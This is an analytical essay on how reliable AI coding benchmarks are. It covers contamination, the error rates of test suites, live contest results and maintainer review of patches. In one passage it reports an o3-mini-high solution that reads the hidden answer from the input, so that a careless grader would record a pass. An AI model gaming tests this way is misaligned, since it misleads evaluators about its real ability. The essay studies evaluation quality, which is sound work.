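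Much of this fall may have causes other than memory. A subsequence that rises and then falls is harder to find than one that only rises, because the program has to work from both ends of the list and combine the results. Zheng, Lin and colleagues also started their detailed analysis from LiveCodeBench problems on which models had previously done well. Some of those successes will have been lucky, so scores would probably have dropped somewhat even on new problems of equal difficulty.

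The wrong answers are better evidence, because some of the failed programs solved the original problem instead of the new one. In one kind of failure, a model recognises the familiar palindrome part of the problem and uses the simple count that solved the original, ignoring the new conditions. Difficulty alone would not explain this particular mistake. However, people who read a question too quickly also make it, and the case studies do not show how common it is among models.

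Generated problems also need generated tests. Zheng, Lin and colleagues have a language model write a slow but simple program, which supplies the right outputs for small inputs. For large inputs, they take a majority vote among faster programs that agreed with the slow one on the small inputs. When checked on programs already known to be right or wrong, the resulting tests accepted 94.5% of the correct programs and rejected 86.0% of the incorrect ones, so about one wrong program in seven would pass.

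Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Benchmark (Still) Useful?*, avoid the need for new answers by rewriting programs without changing what they do. In their benchmarks, the model gets a finished program and has to predict its output or translate it into another language, rather than solve a programming problem. The rewrites rename variables, replace a constant such as 5 with 7 − 2, turn one kind of loop into another, or add a condition that makes no difference.

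On CRUXEval, a benchmark of output prediction, renaming the variables lowered the scores of seven of the ten models by less than three points each. Replacing constants lowered every model's score by between 9 and 25 points. If the models had mainly been reproducing memorised programs, the new names should have lowered scores more. Replacing constants adds a little arithmetic to the task of working through a program without running it, which probably explains at least part of the larger drop.

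The comparison between original and rewritten programs is also uneven, because the original scores cover all the programs in a benchmark, while the rewritten scores cover only those that a given rewrite could change. On a translation benchmark called Avatar, GPT-4o mini's score rose from 72% to 82% when the variables lost their meaningful names, most likely because the 131 programs with renamed variables were easier than the full set of 250.

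Combining several rewrites changed the order of some models. The table gives the percentage of CodeNet programs that three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder translated correctly.

| Model size | Original | New loops, constants and names | New conditions, constants and names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion parameters | 92.70 | 58.21 | 63.66 |
| 14 billion parameters | 86.30 | 58.93 | 69.89 |
| 7 billion parameters | 84.10 | 40.71 | 73.55 |

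In the middle column, the 14-billion-parameter model leads by 0.7 points. At most 100 programs could have their loops rewritten, so each program is worth at least one point, which is more than the lead. The reversal in the last column is larger and harder to dismiss. Guan and colleagues suspect contamination, because the benchmark appeared in January 2024 and Qwen's developers collected training data until February. Those dates make leakage possible, but they don't show that it caused the reversal.

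Their strongest result comes from deliberately leaking CRUXEval into a small Qwen model's training data, which roughly tripled the model's score on the original benchmark. The same training made almost no difference on programs rewritten with new loops, constants and names, although some of the gain remained with other combinations of rewrites. Rewriting therefore removed most of the benefit of having seen the answers, at least for this model. The experiment also shows how much a leak can raise scores when the answers are short, unlike OIBench's solutions, which average 75 lines.

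### Results from live contests

Live contests avoid many of these weaknesses. The setters keep the problems secret until the start, and the human results show how hard they are. A model that takes part during the contest cannot have trained on the problems, and without internet access it cannot look up the answers. Models' Codeforces ratings are weaker evidence because evaluators usually calculate them from finished contests, whose problems a newer model may have trained on.

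At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system reached gold-medal level and ranked behind only five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. A year earlier, OpenAI's system had finished in the 49th percentile.

At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit. GPT-5 solved 11 of them and an experimental model solved the remaining one. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that the system's programs went straight to an official ICPC judge. According to Willison (2025), an OpenAI researcher confirmed that the models could run code but had no internet access. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems, which would have placed it second among the university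 teams.

In 2026, AI systems beat every human contestant at two major contests. OpenAI's system entered an exhibition match at the AtCoder World Tour Finals without internet access and solved all five problems, scoring 8,300 points. The best human scored 4,300, and there were two problems that no human solved. One of the system's developers told viewers that two of the problems were much harder than any AtCoder problem the team had seen. The Decoder reports that the system failed several times at both, then solved the first after about three hours and the other later.

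The IOI followed in August. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a system based on the Nemotron-3-Ultra model that scored 535.4 out of 600 under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The gold-medal threshold was 361.12. The human winner, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, which *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (People's Daily Online, 2026) also reports.

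These results show that high scores don't come only from recall, since no system can recall the solution to a problem that nobody outside the contest has seen. A new problem can still require a familiar technique, and Ginsburg's training data included 22,000 earlier problems. But human contestants also practise on old problems, and much of the reasoning in a contest is working out which techniques apply and how to combine them.

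The results are for whole systems, however, and a model on its own may do much worse. Ginsburg reports that a smaller Nemotron model scored 130 points on the IOI 2025 problems at first and 291 after further training. With a harness that generated, evaluated and refined many programs, it scored 468, enough for a gold medal. A benchmark that allows one attempt without feedback would not measure that last gain.

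Success in live contests does not validate a model's scores on old benchmarks. A model that can solve new problems may also have memorised old ones, and its score on HumanEval or SWE-bench Verified does not show how much came from problem-solving ability and how much from memory. Live contests also cannot replace those benchmarks. The IOI sets about six problems a year, and they are public after the contest, so a model trained later cannot take the same test under the same conditions.

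## The case for keeping fixed test suites and repairing them

Nobody can run a live contest twice. Li and colleagues acknowledged that entering one gives an unbiased result, but they considered it too complicated and unstable to serve as a benchmark. They built CodeContests so that they could test each change to AlphaCode on the same problems.

A fixed suite suits this kind of work because anyone can download it and rerun it as often as they like, without a platform's permission and paying only for computing time. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) call it impermissible to run automated tests through public judges, because the traffic slows the service for human contestants. If an outsider finds a bad test in an open suite, the maintainers can fix it for everyone.

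The advantages of fixed test suites matter little if their verdicts are wrong. Defenders reply that evaluators can measure how often a suite errs and then improve it.

### What wrong verdicts do to a score

To measure a suite's errors, researchers run it on programs whose correctness is already known, usually from the contest's official verdicts. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct programs the suite accepts, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of wrong programs it rejects. A perfect suite has a TPR and TNR of 100%.

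Suppose a model really solves a share *p* of the problems. The suite accepts most of its correct programs and a few of its wrong ones, so

measured score = p·TPR + (1 − p)·(1 − TNR)

If a test suite has a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.85, a model with a true score of 20% gets 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.15, which is 31%. A model with a true score of 80% gets 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.15, which is 79%. The weaker model gains 11 points and the stronger one loses 1, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 48.

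The same formula can be written as

measured score = (1 − TNR) + p·(TPR + TNR − 1)

Every gap between two models' scores is multiplied by the factor in the last bracket, here 0.80. If the two rates are the same for all models and the factor is above zero, the models stay in the right order. But smaller gaps are harder to distinguish from luck, so an evaluator would need roughly 1.6 times as many problems to separate two models with the same confidence. A model that solved every problem would also score only 95%.

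An evaluator who knows both rates can correct the distortion. For the weaker model, (0.31 − 0.15) / 0.80 = 0.20, which is the true score.

A test suite can rank models in the wrong order if it errs more often on one model's programs than on another's. Suppose a suite accepts every correct program, and two models actually solve 50% and 45% of the problems. If 5% of the first model's wrong programs pass, that model scores 52.5%. The second model may tend to write programs that are too slow, which a suite with few large inputs won't catch. If 20% of its wrong programs pass, it scores 56% and ranks above the first.

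### More tests for HumanEval

HumanEval+, Liu and colleagues' 2023 extension of HumanEval, is an early example of a repair. They showed ChatGPT the reference solution to each problem, asked for inputs that might cause trouble, and got about 30 per problem. A program then made up to a thousand more by changing these slightly, for example by adding one to a number or removing an item from a list. They used the reference solution's output as the expected output for each input. For 83 of the 164 problems, they also wrote conditions, such as "n must be positive", to filter out inputs that the problem doesn't allow.

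This method depends on the reference solutions being right, and 18 of them had defects. One function, meant to check whether a date is valid, was missing brackets in the line that rejects the 31st in April, June, September and November. It therefore rejected the 31st in every month, including 31 December 1999. HumanEval's own tests had not exposed the mistake. New tests built on that function would have failed every correct program, so Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions first.

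Scores fell for almost all of the 26 models tested. GPT-4 fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, ChatGPT from 73.2% to 63.4%, and Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, from 71.3% to 67.1%. ChatGPT now passed 104 problems instead of 120, and Phind-CodeLlama passed 110 instead of 117, so the open model moved from three problems behind ChatGPT to six ahead. The old tests had missed more of ChatGPT's mistakes than of Phind-CodeLlama's, which is the unequal case described above, although with so few problems, chance may explain part of the difference.

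Which tests a suite includes matters more than how many it has. Liu and colleagues made a reduced version of their test suite with about 16 tests per problem, and GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it, close to its score on the full set. The best single way to choose tests was to keep those that had caught other models' wrong programs.

### What was wrong with CodeContests

Li and colleagues had tried something similar a year earlier on contest problems. They randomly altered the test inputs they could collect from Codeforces, by changing numbers or swapping characters, and kept an altered input if 30 correct programs all gave the same output for it. They also dropped any validation or test problem that had fewer than five tests beyond the printed examples, or whose additional tests all had the same answer.

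The paper's figure of 4% wrong programs comes from a manual check of 50 accepted programs, one per problem. The paper reports that 46% were wrong or too slow, so 42% gave right answers but were too slow. Before the repair, 62% were wrong and 88% were wrong or too slow.

These figures come from only 50 programs, so 4% is two programs, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. The figures also depend on the model as much as on the suite. In the example with a TPR of 0.95 and a TNR of 0.85, wrong programs account for 12 of the weaker model's 31 points, or 39% of what the suite accepts. On the same tests, they account for 3 of the stronger model's 79 points, or 4%. Li and colleagues' programs came from a small model that had a million attempts at each problem, which gave wrong programs many chances to pass by luck. A better model with one attempt would probably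 have a smaller share of wrong programs among those accepted.

The slow programs passed because the suite had few large inputs. Codeforces cuts off inputs longer than about 400 characters, and small random changes to a short input produce another short input. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that programs took an average of 0.088 seconds on the original tests of the problems they selected. At that scale, efficient and inefficient methods are hard to tell apart. The researchers generated 352,740 tests with larger inputs, on which the slowest 5% of runs took at least 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.15 seconds on the original tests.

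CodeContests also rejected correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran the suite on programs that the dataset lists as correct. Of the 122 test problems with such programs in Python, 35 had at least one that failed. Some of these problems allow several right answers, but the suite accepts only one. In others, the random changes had produced illegal inputs, such as a zero where the problem statement requires a positive number. Li and colleagues' agreement check can miss these inputs because thirty programs may treat the zero alike while another program, equally correct under the stated rules, crashes on it.

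### How CodeContests+ replaced the tests

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, discarded these tests and had a language model write new ones, roughly as a contest setter would. One of their examples is a standard ordering exercise. It is like asking a program to print an order in which a student can take a set of courses when some must come before others.

The model first reads the problem statement, lists the limits on the input and considers what mistakes contestants might make. It then writes a generator, a program that produces inputs, and about 20 commands for running it. One command might produce a short random list of courses, and another a very long chain in which each course requires the one before. The generator can produce an input with a million courses in moments, which a model couldn't type out itself. Each command gives the same input on every machine, so the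 suite stays repeatable.

A program called the validator then checks whether each input obeys the rules. If algebra must come before geometry and geometry before algebra, no order exists, so the validator must reject that input. It reports the broken rule, and the model revises the generator until all its inputs pass. Human setters need this check too. Wang and colleagues mention that one problem at the 2007 ICPC World Finals had an incorrect test.

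A known correct solution then supplies the expected outputs. Comparing against those outputs isn't enough for many problems, because they have more than one correct answer. For example, ten courses with no prerequisites can be taken in 3,628,800 orders, all of them correct. The model therefore writes a checker, which in this case confirms that the order a program printed puts every course after its prerequisites. For problems with a single correct answer, the model picks a ready-made checker, such as one that ignores extra spaces or allows small rounding errors.

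The model can make mistakes at each of these steps. Wang and colleagues run the validator and the checker on the examples in the problem statement, which catches many faults. But if the model has overlooked a rule, the examples will usually still pass, and some illegal inputs will remain.

They ran the new validators on the 1.18 million tests that Li and colleagues had generated, and only 67.1% were legal. Then they compared the old and new suites on 1.72 million programs written by human contestants, using up to 100 correct and 100 wrong programs for each of 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of these problems, the old tests accepted at most a tenth of the correct programs.

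That failure rate is high, but nearly all of these problems are in the CodeContests training set. Published scores come from a separate set of 165 problems. *Large Language Monkeys* reports 35 faulty problems in that set, which is a better guide to how reliable the scores are.

The new suite did much better with fewer tests. Wang and colleagues counted the problems on which both the TPR and the TNR reached a given threshold. With 25 tests per problem, CodeContests+ had over 80% more such problems than the old suite had with 101. With 98, it had almost twice as many. The comparison took more than 300 million program runs, far more than any contest platform would allow.

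### How accurate the repaired suites are

*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared five test suites on the same 7,538 problems, using 195,988 programs by contestants, half of them correct. TACO and HardTests are two other collections with tests generated by language models. The paper's own method, also called AutoCode, resembles that of CodeContests+, but the model writes three validators and the method keeps the one that best separates legal from illegal inputs in a trial set of 40, most of them only just illegal. The last column gives the result of the formula above for two models whose true scores are 60 points apart.

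| Suite | Correct programs accepted (TPR) | Wrong programs rejected (TNR) | A 60-point gap becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 53.7% | 92.3% | 28 points |
| CodeContests+ | 68.4% | 91.4% | 36 points |
| TACO | 73.1% | 88.5% | 37 points |
| HardTests | 74.2% | 87.9% | 37 points |
| AutoCode | 85.9% | 96.3% | 49 points |

In all five suites, the larger fault is rejecting correct programs, although much of the debate about offline suites concerns wrong programs that pass. Adding tests can't fix this, because another test can only reject more programs. Fixing it requires removing the illegal inputs and writing the missing checkers.

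Shi and colleagues got very different figures for two of the same suites. On their 2,000 problems, CodeContests accepted 99% of correct programs for problems with one right answer and 85% for problems with several. CodeContests+ accepted 96% to 97% for both kinds of problem. The figures differ partly because Shi and colleagues first removed illegal inputs from every suite and used their own improved checkers, which removed the main reasons for rejecting correct programs. They also ran only C++ programs, on a copy of Codeforces' own compilers and settings. A suite's error rates therefore depend on the machine and software that run it, and a published TPR is of limited use without those details.

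Chambon and colleagues measured how much the machine can affect a program's speed ranking by rerunning unchanged programs on computers that were also training a model. Each program's ranking against human solutions moved by 41 percentile points on average. A pass-or-fail time limit is less sensitive to such differences than a ranking.

On newer problems, the best results nearly match the official judge's. Zhou and colleagues applied AutoCode to 720 recent Codeforces problems, with 33 programs written by language models for each, and 98.7% of the verdicts matched the official ones. At those error rates, a gap of 60 points would shrink by less than two points. They used a stronger model to write the tests and a different mix of programs than for the table above, so the improvement doesn't all come from the method.

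### Official tests, experts and targeted attacks

Some contest organisers publish their own tests, so nobody else has to write them. For *OJBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 232 problems from the ICPC and China's national olympiad for school pupils, with about 32 official tests per problem. They dropped problems that need a checker and problems on which contestants' correct programs failed. When they graded models on more of the tests, every model's score fell, including those of strong reasoning models such as o4-mini.

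A fall like this is partly guaranteed, because a program must pass every test, so adding tests can never raise the score. It is evidence of false positives only if the extra tests are sound. They probably are here, because they are official and programs known to be correct passed them. The result is a reason to be wary of results from anyone who runs only part of a suite to save time.

*AetherCode* relies on experts to strengthen its tests. Its developers collected more than 30,000 human solutions to 456 problems, with at least 5 correct and 20 wrong solutions per problem. They generated tests with the CodeContests+ method and checked the validators by hand. Then 67 competitive programmers, most of them with Codeforces ratings above 2000, wrote more tests to catch the wrong solutions that had passed. Reviewers who had each won at least three ICPC gold medals audited the final tests.

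*AetherCode*'s finished suite has a TPR and a TNR of 100% on the collected solutions. The experts kept adding tests until the incorrect solutions in that collection failed, which makes the perfect score less impressive. Even if the solutions had been new to the suite, 20 rejections out of 20 for a given problem would be compatible with a true TNR as low as about 86%. The expert audit is a better reason to trust the tests than the perfect score.

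A measured TNR also depends on which wrong programs are used. For their set of graded programs for USACO problems, Deng and colleagues chose rejected programs from five bands of official scores, ranging from programs that failed most tests to near misses. Almost any suite would have a high TNR if it were measured only on programs from the lowest band.

Shi and colleagues built CodeHacker to catch nearly correct programs that a test suite has wrongly accepted. It takes one such program and searches for an input that breaks it, as Codeforces contestants do when they hack each other's solutions. A language model reads the program, runs it on small inputs to confirm a suspected weakness, and writes a generator for an input that exploits it. The attack counts only if the input is legal, a trusted solution handles it correctly and the target program fails. Before starting, the system attacks its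 own validators and checkers in a similar way, and people repair the few that it can't get right.

CodeContests+ accepted about 15% of contestants' wrong programs. Adding CodeHacker's inputs cut that to about 4% and barely changed the share of correct programs accepted. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a similar case, where a program passed every benchmark test for a problem but failed on an input that a model found.

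Models' scores changed less than the suite did. DeepSeek V3.2 fell from 83.3% to 81.6%, and Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, fell from 51.0% to 47.5%. Gemini-3.0-Flash went from leading GPT-5-Mini by 0.2 points to trailing it by 0.2, a change too small to mean much.

According to the formula, if models' wrong programs had passed the old tests as often as contestants' did, DeepSeek V3.2 should have lost about 1.7 points, and it did. Qwen3-32B should have lost about 6 points but lost only 3.5. One possible reason is that a weaker model makes cruder mistakes, which the old tests already caught. Another is that Shi and colleagues aimed the new inputs at contestants' programs, so those inputs may miss mistakes that only models make. In either case, error rates measured on human programs don't apply exactly to models, and using them to correct Qwen3-32B's score would overcorrect it.

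As suites improve, the official verdicts also limit further repair. If a repaired suite rejects a program that the contest accepted, the new test may be illegal, or the contest's own tests may have missed a mistake. Chambon and colleagues faced this question throughout their repair of CodeContests and usually discarded the doubtful material. They kept 2,723 of the original 12,275 problems.

### Publishing the repairs with the score

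Readers benefit from repairs only if they know about them. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (November 2026), Ganhotra proposed that no leaderboard should publish a score without an audit trail. The trail would record how people had reviewed the benchmark, what they had removed, which unstated requirements its tests impose, what its maintainers had done to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. Where part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also give a score for that part.

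The proposal responds to problems with repository benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified was itself a repair of SWE-bench, and OpenAI abandoned it after 18 months. OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, until it estimated in its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published this finding without identifying the broken tasks.

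If a model resolves 75 of 100 tasks and 30 of the 100 are faulty, its score on the 70 sound tasks could be anywhere from 64% (45 of 70), if it passed every faulty task, to 100%, if it passed only five of them. Anyone with the list of faulty tasks and the model's results could work out the true figure in minutes.

Ganhotra would hold companies' internal benchmarks to the same standard. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE but did not disclose what the test contained or how it was vetted. Outsiders would still have to take an audit trail for such a test partly on trust, because they couldn't compare it with the tasks. They could make that comparison for an open contest suite, whose audit trail could also include the TPR and TNR and the programs used to measure them.

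Scores from before and after a repair are not comparable, a problem that an audit trail would also help with. For example, a 2023 score on HumanEval and a 2026 score on HumanEval+ come from different tests. If evaluators publish the models' programs as well as the scores, anyone can grade the old programs on the new tests without rerunning the old models.

Better tests don't fix contamination. HumanEval+ has the same 164 problems as HumanEval, and a model that has memorized a correct solution will pass no matter how many tests are added. Better tests also don't make the problems harder, so a suite that the best models have nearly solved will stay close to saturation after a repair.

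No finite set of tests can rule out every mistake. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests*, a paper by Stanford researchers, concludes that benchmarks should require a computer-checkable proof that the program meets a formal specification. Such a proof would cover all inputs, but people or models would have to write the specifications, and these could be wrong in the way HumanEval's date function was.

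## The case that pass rates say little about reasoning

The most sceptical critics would not accept a pass as a measure of reasoning even if a formal proof established that the program worked and a new problem ruled out a remembered answer. A pass doesn't show whether the model derived its method, recognised a familiar type of problem or made a lucky guess. It also doesn't show whether anyone would want to maintain the code.

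In one contest problem, a program must work out a hidden expression by putting up to 500 queries to the judge. *LiveCodeBench Pro* reprints an answer by OpenAI's o3-mini-high that instead checks whether the input already contains the expression, as it can when Codeforces users test a hack, and if so prints it. The trick is useless with the real judge, which doesn't supply the expression, but a careless offline suite that did supply it would record a pass. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) checks for shortcuts in 3,528 solutions from eleven models to mathematics and science problems.

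Critics often conflate the complaint that pass rates don't measure reasoning with the complaint that they don't measure useful engineering. A contest program can use a clever idea and still be unreadable, while a patch that replaces an outdated function call throughout a project may be valuable but take little thought. Maintainers' rejection of a model's patches is therefore weak evidence about whether the model can reason, and a contest medal is equally weak evidence about whether its code is maintainable.

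### What olympiad medallists found in the failures

*LiveCodeBench Pro* (June 2025) examines which abilities a contest score reflects. Its 584 problems come from Codeforces, the ICPC, the IOI and similar contests, and each was saved as its contest opened, before any solution was online. Saving a problem early doesn't protect a test run months later, when solutions may be online. The models ran without tools.

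Olympiad medallists then labelled the problems by what makes them hard:

- Knowledge-heavy problems are much easier for someone who knows the right technique. One asks how few digits of a string of zeros and ones must change for it to appear inside a longer string. A contestant who knows the fast Fourier transform, a standard way to multiply long sequences quickly, has little left to do but write the code.
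- Logic-heavy problems need a long and careful derivation. In one, the program counts the ways to split a list of numbers into groups whose spreads add up to no more than a given limit.
- Observation-heavy problems depend on a single insight, after which the program is short. In one, two players take turns painting over red and blue cells. The values that decide the winner turn out to repeat every 34 cells once a row is long enough.

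The team also adjusted its ratings for difficulty. On Codeforces, a contestant rated 2000 has an even chance of solving a problem rated 2000. If a model solves a share *p* of problems with difficulty *d*, its rating is therefore roughly

r = d + 400·log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

The full method finds the rating that best fits all of a model's successes and failures, and pulls it towards a preset value so that a few results can't produce an extreme rating.

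This adjustment can reverse a conclusion. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems that call for "two pointers", a way of scanning a list from two positions at once. It solved only 37% of those that call for a segment tree, a structure for answering questions about parts of a list. But the average difficulty was 1777 for the two-pointer problems and 2629 for the segment-tree problems, so the formula gives ratings of 1968 and 2537. The full method gives 1923 and 2495, so by either calculation the model was much stronger on segment-tree problems.

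The table shows five of the 20 original results, as percentages of problems solved in one attempt. Easy problems are rated up to 2000, medium ones up to 3000 and hard ones above that.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 83.1 | 53.5 | 0 | 2116 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.4 | 25.4 | 0 | 1992 |
| o3-mini | 77.5 | 16.9 | 0 | 1777 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 56.3 | 9.9 | 0 | 1442 |
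| GPT-4.1 | 23.9 | 0 | 0 | 889 |

Every percentage for the easy and medium tiers is a multiple of 1/71, so the team evidently used 71 problems from each. If the hard tier was the same size, a model that can solve 4% of hard problems would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of scoring zero.

The models' ratings differed sharply between types of problem. o4-mini-high performed above grandmaster level, one of the highest Codeforces ranks, only on combinatorics, segment trees and dynamic programming. On game theory and other observation-heavy types, most models rated below 1500. The effect of reasoning training also varied by problem type. In combinatorics, DeepSeek R1 was nearly 1,400 points ahead of DeepSeek V3, which lacks that training. In game theory, R1 gained little over V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse with its reasoning mode on.

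The team concluded that the models' high scores came largely from accurate coding and from tools, "not superior reasoning". Its results only partly support this, because o4-mini-high did best on combinatorics and dynamic programming, which the medallists themselves labelled logic-heavy. The team suggests that memorised outlines of code help with such problems, but it didn't test this.

The models' weakness on observation-heavy problems may also be partly due to the harness, which didn't let them run code. A person can find the 34-cell pattern by running a small program and looking at the output.

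Giving o4-mini ten attempts per problem instead of one, at its medium reasoning setting, raised its rating from 1793 to 2334. Game theory, greedy problems (where the program makes the best-looking choice at each step) and problems with many separate cases were among the five types that gained most. The team attributes this to the fact that a model can often guess the rule in such problems. This supports the critics, because a solution passes whether the model guessed the rule or derived it.

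The medallists also compared 125 of o3-mini's rejected programs with 125 from human contestants of similar rating. The model's programs had 34 more errors in the logic of the algorithm than the humans' programs and 25 fewer in its implementation. The model also had 45 more programs that failed on the examples printed in the problem, much as Yang and colleagues had found for other models.

This comparison is less direct evidence of weak reasoning behind good coding than it seems. Both samples have 125 failures, so a contestant who makes fewer coding slips will have a larger share of conceptual errors, however good their ideas are. People also tend to submit nothing when they have no idea how to solve a problem, whereas the evaluation collected an answer from the model every time, so some of the model's conceptual errors are on problems that a person would have left blank.

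The 2025 scores are out of date. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), gives that model a rating of 2887 on the benchmark, compared with 2439 for Gemini 3 Pro and 2393 for GPT-5.2. A contestant rated 2887 has about a one-in-three chance of solving a problem rated 3000, while one rated 2116 has a chance below 1%. Sakana's Fugu-Ultra has since scored higher than every available model, according to *Fugu blends models task by task*, although it divides work among several models. OpenAI's success on two AtCoder finals problems that no human solved also shows that models can now solve some hard new problems.

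A higher rating doesn't show whether a model is still weak on observation-heavy problems, and later users of the benchmark have mostly reported less detail. According to its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, Meta ran the April to June 2025 problems, the newest set with complete tests, on its own machines and averaged the pass rate over four attempts. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives pass rates for only the easy and medium tiers.

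*Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) breaks down results by algorithm type and difficulty. It tests GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 315 Codeforces problems, balanced across seven types and three levels of difficulty. A breakdown this detailed needs far more problems than an overall score does. An even split leaves 15 problems for each combination of type and difficulty, so a single problem changes that combination's pass rate by nearly seven percentage points.

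### Asking a model to break a program

Another approach is to test understanding directly. Someone who understands a problem should be able to find an input on which a wrong program fails, as Liu and colleagues did when they gave ChatGPT's list function the numbers 6, 8 and 1. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) turns this task into a benchmark called REFUTE.

REFUTE has 324 wrong programs, each for a different Codeforces problem from 2024 or early 2025. The model reads the problem and the wrong program, then writes a program that prints a test input. The model succeeds if the input is legal and the wrong program's output differs from a correct program's.

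OpenAI's o3-mini (high), the best model tested, broke 8.6% of the programs when it received no worked examples. Its Codeforces rating implied that it could solve 48.7% of the same problems. The figures for DeepSeek R1 were 5.8% and 44.0%. When Sinha and colleagues showed o3-mini the correct solution, its score rose only to 9.3%, about two more programs. Letting it run code and revise its answer didn't help either.

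The gap between 9% and 49% exaggerates how much harder it is to break a program than to solve the problem. The 49% is estimated from a published rating, not measured on these problems. The wrong programs were also unusually hard to break. Sinha and colleagues gave priority to those that had passed every official test until another user hacked them, and then to those that had passed the most tests before failing. They also discarded 58 of 403 candidates because random inputs could break them within a minute. They removed the easiest problems too, but otherwise did not choose problems for being hard to solve.

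The correct solution helped little, and success had no clear relation to a problem's difficulty. These results are more telling, because both factors should have made a difference if breaking programs depended mainly on knowing how to solve the problem.

Yet some of the failures came from the method the models chose. They rarely tried random search, which people often use to find inputs that make a program fail. Sinha and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 write a generator of random inputs, then compared each program's outputs with those of the correct solution. This broke 15.1% of the programs. o3-mini broke fewer with every strategy they tried, although it is a much stronger problem solver than V3.

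A year later, Shi and colleagues still argued that finding such an input is often no easier than solving the problem, and they built a successor benchmark, CodeHackerBench, around the task. But going by the figures for its repair of CodeContests+, their own system broke roughly three-quarters of the contestants' wrong programs that the suite had accepted. This result isn't comparable with o3-mini's 9%, because the system could run code and compare results with a trusted solution, and the programs had not been filtered as strictly as in REFUTE.

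Disproving a conjecture with a counterexample is a close equivalent in mathematics. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) sets 1,058 such problems in a formal language that a computer can check. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 21 with one attempt per problem and 82 with nine. With one attempt, a model trained for the task solved 95 more than the best of the other models, so low scores on an unfamiliar task may partly reflect a lack of training.

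*GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) reports more than 15 counterexamples that GPT Pro helped to find over twelve months, in combinatorics, number theory and other fields. A list of successes doesn't give a success rate, but given these results, REFUTE's scores don't show that language models are unable to falsify a claim.

Even in newer models, solving more problems doesn't always mean understanding them better. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) pairs engineering problems with flawed versions that a careful solver should reject. GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 sound problems and rejected 28 of 30 flawed ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and rejected only 7. A ranking based only on solved problems would put Opus 4.8 slightly ahead. Across all the models tested, those that solved more problems also tended to reject more flawed ones, with a rank correlation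 of 0.70. These aren't programming problems and the models had no tools, so the result applies to code only by analogy.

### Patches that pass the tests and fail review

Evidence for the complaint about engineering comes mainly from repository tasks. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

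The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model whose patches the maintainers accepted on 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 points lower on average than they did on the automated tests. Without it, the difference was 35 points. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass.

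METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in the adjustment. The approval rate is based on only 47 human fixes, so the true rate could plausibly lie between about 54% and 80%, and the adjusted score of the model in the example could be from 43% to 63%. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the old fixes. On the other hand, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

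Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, and better tests could catch these false positives. They rejected others that worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, which tests of behaviour can't detect. Claude Opus 4 improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly by replacing patches that failed the tests with patches that failed only on code quality, so its benchmark score rose while the share of patches that maintainers would accept hardly changed.

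METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers normally revise a change after a reviewer comments on it, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. METR also found that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising more slowly than the test scores, but the difference was no longer significant when METR counted only models that were state of the art when released.

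Since then, test scores have nearly reached their ceiling. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned version of the repository benchmark described earlier, reports that the leading models solve about 99% of its 642 tasks, and that the best system failed only four. In the same month, the top score on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) was 45.5%, by Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Kimi K3 scored 17.7%.

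FrontierCode grades whether a change is good enough to merge. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The criteria cover correct behaviour, sensible design and thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that a capable developer would infer from the request and the existing code. For example, if a user reports a bug that also exists in related code, the model should fix it in both places. A solution that misses a "blocking" criterion scores zero, and other solutions receive a weighted score.

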